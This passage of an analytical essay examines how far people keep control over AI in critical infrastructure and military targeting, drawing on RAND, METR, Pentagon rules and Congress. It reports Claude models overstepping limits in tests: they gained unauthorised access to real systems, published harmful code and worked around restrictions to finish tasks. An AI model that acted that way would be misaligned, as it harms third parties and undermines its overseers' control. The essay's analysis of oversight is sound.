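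They also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, while "strict" loss of control means human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and assessed 40 scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough to plot by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. Most of those 12 were bounded. A grid failure that lasted for weeks could count as bounded even if people eventually regained control.

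Stix and colleagues do not expect their restrictions to hold forever. An AI with less access is less useful, so companies and armies will be tempted to give it more. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, which could happen even if alignment were solved. For example, older GPT models, when asked about one obscure string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead.

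Stix and colleagues conclude that a loss of control would then be very likely at some point, because nobody could guarantee that an AI would never malfunction. This conclusion is weaker than their practical advice. Almost anything that stays possible will eventually happen, but how long it takes matters a great deal. The chance of a disaster reaches 50% after about 69 years if the risk is a constant 1% a year, and after about 6,900 years if it is 0.01%. They deliberately give no probabilities, so we can't tell from their argument which case is closer to the truth.

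### Robots that a software update could turn

The hostile software update that RAND warned about would combine most of these dangers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which hijacked drones and vehicles attack oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless cars and trains block the routes emergency crews would use. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle about a third of US container traffic.

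In the scenario, if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might also be too few trained people to restore services once nobody trusted the robots.

RAND's researchers still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing safety practice could contain much of the danger. They suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an approved charging station, so that no one could change a whole fleet while it was at work. They also suggest that a broken robot should be able to move somewhere safe to shut down and wait for repair, giving priority to avoiding people, then critical infrastructure.

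Vermeer and colleagues also prefer specialised robots, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid. In the dispute between Lee and Cotra, the simple machines that Lee expects factories to keep would therefore be safer, while Cotra's general-purpose robots would be the most useful to an attacker. RAND's researchers admit that they know few ways, if any, to restrict such robots without some economic cost.

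### What Anthropic's models did with real access

The best recent evidence about AI with too much access comes from Anthropic's tests. In several hacking exercises, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

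Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the code was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them. Claude's error therefore spread partly through another organisation's automation before anyone stepped in.

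Anthropic reported in July that the models did not copy themselves elsewhere or deliberately try to escape. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes what happened to two alignment problems as well as a security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports this explanation, because the institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards for these hacking tests, so the rate of about one in five is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

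Anthropic also took until August to discover one of the four earlier cases, which happened in January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so checking AI on this scale already depends on AI. The search found no other cases as serious, which is reassuring, although most of the records probably gave a model little opportunity to do harm.

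Milder incidents have occurred in both Anthropic's tests and its own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of these cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

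The harm was small mostly because the models could reach only websites and computers. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task would be much more dangerous in a chemical plant, where many restrictions exist to prevent explosions. These incidents are a good reason to test for this behavior before giving an AI control of a plant's valves, though they don't show that Claude would behave that way there.

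### When limited ability is the main protection

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, which it thinks would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed.

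METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the safeguards or alignment training would have justified the same conclusion. In their view, the company's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and its methods might not detect an increase in risk.

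The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. But METR had reached similar conclusions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also based its judgement partly on what the models could not do. In May 2026, METR (2026) was not persuaded by Anthropic's own evidence that an earlier model posed little risk of automating AI research dangerously, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

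When Anthropic (2025) assessed an earlier model, it found that the model's limited ability gave strong reassurance against plans that would take a long series of reliable, undetected steps, but less against harm from a single action. Building an AI into a critical system removes many of those steps. A model that could never take over a power station by itself might still wreck one if the owner had put it in charge. People can therefore lose this protection by installing an AI somewhere new, even if the AI hasn't improved.

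The protection also weakens as AI companies improve their models, and it may be hard to tell when it has gone. The blog post about Anthropic's document says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to measure further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers.

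If a company relies mainly on its AI being unable to do much harm, it needs other protections before the AI improves. This is especially difficult when the AI is a service that another company updates. A power company might carefully test one model, connect it to the grid and receive a much more capable one six months later. It would be safer to treat every major update as a new installation and to test it with less access first.

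### What aviation and power grids suggest

Many engineers would answer that integration also makes technology safer, because people put up with an unreliable chatbot in an office but would not knowingly put unreliable software in an airliner. Regulators demand tests, courts make companies pay for accidents, and operators keep backups. Airliners became far safer during the decades when autopilots took over more of the flying. Vermeer and colleagues cite the US agencies that regulate aviation and investigate its accidents as models for governing robots.

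Power grids have similar protections. Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one major line or power station. In 2003 a failure of alarm software in Ohio helped a local fault grow into a blackout affecting about 50 million people, and Congress later made reliability standards mandatory. Workers who can operate equipment by hand are another protection. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and restored it manually within hours. This would have taken longer if they had lost that skill.

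This record is good evidence against the idea that more automation always means less control. AI may not get the same protection, because it is much harder to test. To be 95% confident that a system causes fewer than one disaster in 1,000 years, testers need about three times that long, or 3,000 years of operation, without a disaster. (If the true rate were one in 1,000 years, a run that long without a disaster would happen only about 5% of the time.) A thousand power stations could provide this in three years, but only if the AI stayed the same throughout and its faults at one station were independent of its faults at the others. AI companies replace their models much more often than every three years.

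Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers test the parts and calculate how likely it is that every backup will fail at once. They can do this because they understand how the parts work together. But nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates.

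Backups also have to be different from the systems they replace. If two systems each fail on one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If a tenth of the failures affect both, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Airbus reduces this risk by using different kinds of flight computer, with software from separate teams. Britain's air traffic service ran the same software on its main planning system and its backup, and in August 2023 one unusual flight plan shut down both within seconds. This disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people, but staff kept the skies safe because they could still enter flight plans by hand, though slowly, and could reduce the number of flights.

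Liability works best when harm is easy to trace and the company can afford to pay. Both conditions usually hold for a plane crash, but neither holds for a gradual loss of skill, since no victim could sue over it until something went wrong. The 737 Max also shows that testing and the threat of lawsuits can fail even in a carefully regulated industry. Boeing had told pilots very little about the plane's faulty system, which relied on a single sensor.

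AI in critical systems could become as safe as aviation, but only if owners pay for separate backups, keep people in practice at running the systems themselves, and accept slower updates. The case for optimism is strongest for narrow systems with fixed limits, such as the software that controls a data centre's cooling, and weakest for general-purpose AI that changes every few months and has access to many industries at once.

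### Evidence that would decide between them

Regular shutdown drills would provide the clearest evidence of whether operators are keeping control. A grid company could turn off its AI on a random day each year, with a working backup ready, and record how much power it still delivered and how long staff took to regain full control. If recovery times stayed short while the AI took on more work, the optimists would be right. If the times grew, or the company decided a drill had become too dangerous, it would already be losing the ability to stop the AI.

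Records of failures would show whether problems stay where they start. Investigators would need to know how many sites each fault affected, whether the backup also failed and how much damage occurred before a person noticed. The number of incidents alone would be misleading, because it would rise as companies used more AI even if each system became safer. Incidents per million actions would be a fairer measure. Painter (2026) stressed to a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Airlines already share reports of near misses, and AI operators could do the same.

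Outside reviews could also become more informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that rival companies can take part in a joint review. The most convincing review would show that safeguards would stop a model that was capable of causing a catastrophe in its current position. If reviewers can still call the risk low only because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, there will be little reason to trust those models with a power grid once they become capable enough.

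## Whether laws and commanders will keep people in the decision

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can choose to stay in charge of AI, but they left military AI out of their argument. That choice is harder in war, because an enemy may benefit from every second a person spends deciding. Armed forces have rules about human control, but the rules leave a lot to commanders' judgment, and outsiders can rarely tell how well anyone follows them.

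### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the term is flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

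The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The policy requires human judgement, but a person does not have to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement by studying an area, deciding that a weapon is suitable for it and launching the weapon, which then picks its own targets.

Instead, the directive requires extra reviews for most of them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check that it can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating it. A substantial change to its algorithms or types of target requires a new review.

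A weapon escapes this review if an operator selects the targets. The operator may choose one target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count. Applied to some examples, the rules would work roughly like this:

| System | How the directive would treat it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
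| Drone that attacks any tank of one model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | Autonomous but supervised, for defence | No |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Probably outside the directive, since it isn't a weapon | No |
| Software that attacks enemy computers | Outside the directive | No |

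The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any waiver, to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, each year through 2029, to report which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The directive also binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover police, border forces or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023 but, according to Breaking Defense, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

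### The 2026 argument over definitions

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the old directive's phrase about human judgement instead of clearing up the ambiguity. Some flexibility is sensible, since a sailor facing a missile has far less time to decide than an officer planning a strike on a city. But without a stated minimum, it is very hard to show that a commander used too little judgement.

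A newer criticism is that the definitions focus too much on fully autonomous weapons. ARI argues that these are an old concern and that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work. The table supports this criticism. Under the directive's definitions, an officer who approved a hundred AI recommendations an hour would still count as having selected every target, while a drone that chose one tank by itself would need approval from top Pentagon officials.

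The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a similar warning that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Noah Tan, in Just Security, thinks the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Extending them to cover recommendation software would probably do more for human control than improving the definition of a drone.

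### The defence bill for 2027

A directive is only department policy, so a defence secretary can change it. Congress may write some of it into law through the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October.

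The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the main provisions. The bill would keep the undefined phrase about appropriate judgement but add some things that an inspector could check:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack.
- Fail-safes must allow manual control.
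- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- A central register must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Most of this language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed that also sets a policy of "maximizing autonomy". The committee likewise wants the Pentagon to use these weapons as much as possible. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Republican majority included the Coons-Reed language in its draft, so human control has some support in both parties, at least when it is combined with greater use of autonomous weapons.

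Testing may be the weak point. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

These provisions have no force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research include a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships but none on human judgement over force. Congress often puts general policy in later parts of a defence bill, so this does not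 show that negotiators dropped the Senate's rules.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

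AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the narrower one might cover only the decision to start a campaign, after which machines could choose every target.

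Bessent cited no published text and described no way to check compliance. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding rests on one official's account of a conversation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be a good time to publish something more precise.

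Even a precisely worded rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone can fly with the requirement for human approval switched on or off, and the difference may be one line of software. Russia's V2U drones are unusually easy to classify because they have no link to an operator. A drone that has a radio might still attack without an operator's approval.

#### Nuclear weapons

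The understanding had a forerunner in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement also included no way to check compliance, but it was easier for both sides to accept because nuclear decisions are few and neither government gains much by letting a machine make them.

The Senate committee's bill would turn the American half of this into law by forbidding the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

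A person can make the final decision and still depend heavily on a machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A ban on automated launches would keep someone like Petrov in place, but it wouldn't ensure that he had the time, independent information or confidence to doubt the machine.

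### Slow progress at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons since 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 campaign groups have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate.

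The group was supposed to prepare the elements of an agreement in time for a 2026 review conference, but in March it still had not agreed on a definition. It also works by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty, and those with the most advanced weapons have less reason than others to hurry.

The United States issued its own declaration on responsible military AI in 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is voluntary, which probably helps explain why it gained support quickly and why it restricts states so little.

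### How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at AI projects inside the Pentagon. It surveyed ten officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

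- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
- Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

The first result is not necessarily bad, since testing is supposed to find risks. The third is more worrying, because people cannot correct a system they are not watching. But the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and most teams had at least started to follow the guidelines. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

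Staffing is the clearest evidence of how much the Pentagon values this work. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, about one person for every hundred projects, and it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to deal with understaffing and clarify who oversees military AI, but by 22 October it had done neither.

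### Did AI targeting outrun human checks in Iran?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting, because AI reduces the time they have to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI, though the strike alone doesn't show that AI chose the school or that an officer failed to check.

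The best-established fact is that US forces hit 1,000 or more targets on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. The US commander says people make the final decisions. That and the witnesses' accounts can both be true, because a person can approve a target without really examining it.

The pace alone doesn't show whether people had time to review each target, because officers can work in parallel. Each target could have had about 29 minutes of one officer's attention if 20 officers were reviewing targets at all times, but less than three minutes if only two were. Planners may also have studied many of the targets for months before the war. To show that machines proposed targets faster than people could review them, critics would need to know how many officers reviewed targets, how long they took and what they rejected.

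### Anthropic's refusal

The sharpest dispute over human control in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and reportedly in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

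According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict its use. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax its usage policy but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's position was about who should set the limits on military use. An army can't easily plan an operation if a supplier may object, and there is a reasonable argument that elected governments should set the limits rather than companies. But Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous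 weapons, so "all lawful purposes" would include them.

Events then moved quickly:

1. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it, and allowed up to six months to phase out its products.
2. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the orders in two courts.
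3. On 26 March, a district court in California temporarily blocked them.
4. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend them. The Congressional Research Service says this undid the first court's decision.

As of late April the restrictions were back in force, and neither court had made a final ruling. As far as the public knew, the two sides were arguing about a future use.

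The day after Trump ordered the Pentagon to drop Claude at once, US warships were firing missiles at Iran, and the military reportedly used Claude in that war through Maven. If those reports are right, the Pentagon depended on Claude too much to comply immediately. The dispute also offers little evidence that companies can protect human control. Anthropic objected because the AI was unreliable, so its objection may lapse as the models improve, and the Pentagon had three other suppliers.

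Microsoft has proposed a stricter principle for its own models. Its draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The directive similarly requires a weapon to break off if it can't stay within its commander's limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a company's code does not bind the armies that buy its products.

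### Why commanders might remove people

Commanders may keep shortening the time for human control without ever deciding to give it up. Suppose a missile launcher is visible for three minutes before it drives off, and a drone needs two minutes to reach it. An officer then has one minute to approve the attack. If the launcher's crew learns to leave after two minutes, the officer has no time left and must either approve such attacks in advance or let the launcher escape.

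Fear of rivals adds to this pressure. US officials have said they might have to develop autonomous weapons if competitors did. In a January speech, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". The Brennan Center quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, blaming excessive regulation for the West's weakness against China. Palantir supplies Maven, so it would profit from faster adoption, but many officers who own no shares in it have the same worry.

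An agreement like the one Bessent described could reduce this pressure if each side believed the other was complying. Without a way to check, a cautious general will probably assume the enemy is cheating.

### Why commanders might keep them

Armed forces also have selfish reasons to keep people involved. The first is reliability. A weapon that misidentifies its target can kill the soldiers who launched it or start a fight with a neutral country.

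Commanders also want forces that stop when ordered. A drone without a radio can't receive news of a ceasefire, and a thousand such drones could restart a war by continuing to attack after both governments had agreed to end it.

Legal responsibility is another reason. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, so an officer can't simply blame the software. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would define a weapon's "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over it. A commander who expected to be held personally responsible for a weapon's mistakes would have a strong reason to ask how it worked.

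Some of these reasons may last longer than others. Better machines would weaken the argument from reliability, and perhaps the one from discipline too, since a machine that always obeyed would be more disciplined than any soldier. Legal responsibility doesn't depend on how well the machines perform, but an army could formally satisfy the law by having an officer sign for thousands of attacks he had no time to understand.

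### How to tell whether a human check is real

An army could measure the difference between a real check and a signature.

**Time per decision** is the simplest measure of how much a person contributes. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a militant in Gaza, mostly confirming that the target was male. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is accurate, a person reviewed each target but added very little to the decision. A reviewer needs enough time to look at recent pictures, check for civilians and ask a question. The shortest times matter more than the average, because a long review of one target doesn't make up for a rushed review of another.

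**The rate of refusals** shows whether reviewers ever disagree with the machine. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If officers refuse only 20, they approve at least 80 wrong targets. Outside an exercise, though, nobody knows how many recommendations are wrong, so a low rate could mean accurate software or careless officers.

Trainers could test whether officers are checking the software's recommendations by hiding known mistakes among them. If the officers caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes, they would be checking. Trainers could also secretly make the software worse for a day. If refusals didn't rise, the officers would be approving whatever the software recommended. The army would have to protect officers who refused, because anyone who must justify every refusal to a general, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve.

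Testing **the power to stop** requires a different exercise. A commander would order a halt at a random moment during a mock attack, and referees would count how many weapons broke off in time. They would then repeat the exercise with the radio links jammed. Some weapons would presumably continue the attack, and for those the only human decision is the one made before launch.

That decision can still be meaningful if it is narrow. A commander who lets a drone attack tanks within one square kilometre for ten minutes can first check the area for buses and friendly vehicles, which isn't possible when the drone is released over a whole province for a day. For weapons that nobody can recall, the permitted area, time and types of target are therefore the best measure of how much a person has decided.

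The records and incident register in the Senate committee's bill would supply much of this information. The military could keep the details of individual strikes secret and still give Congress the review times, refusal rates and results of halt exercises each year. If review times kept shrinking while refusals fell towards zero, Congress would know that people were leaving the decision, even if an officer still approved every strike.
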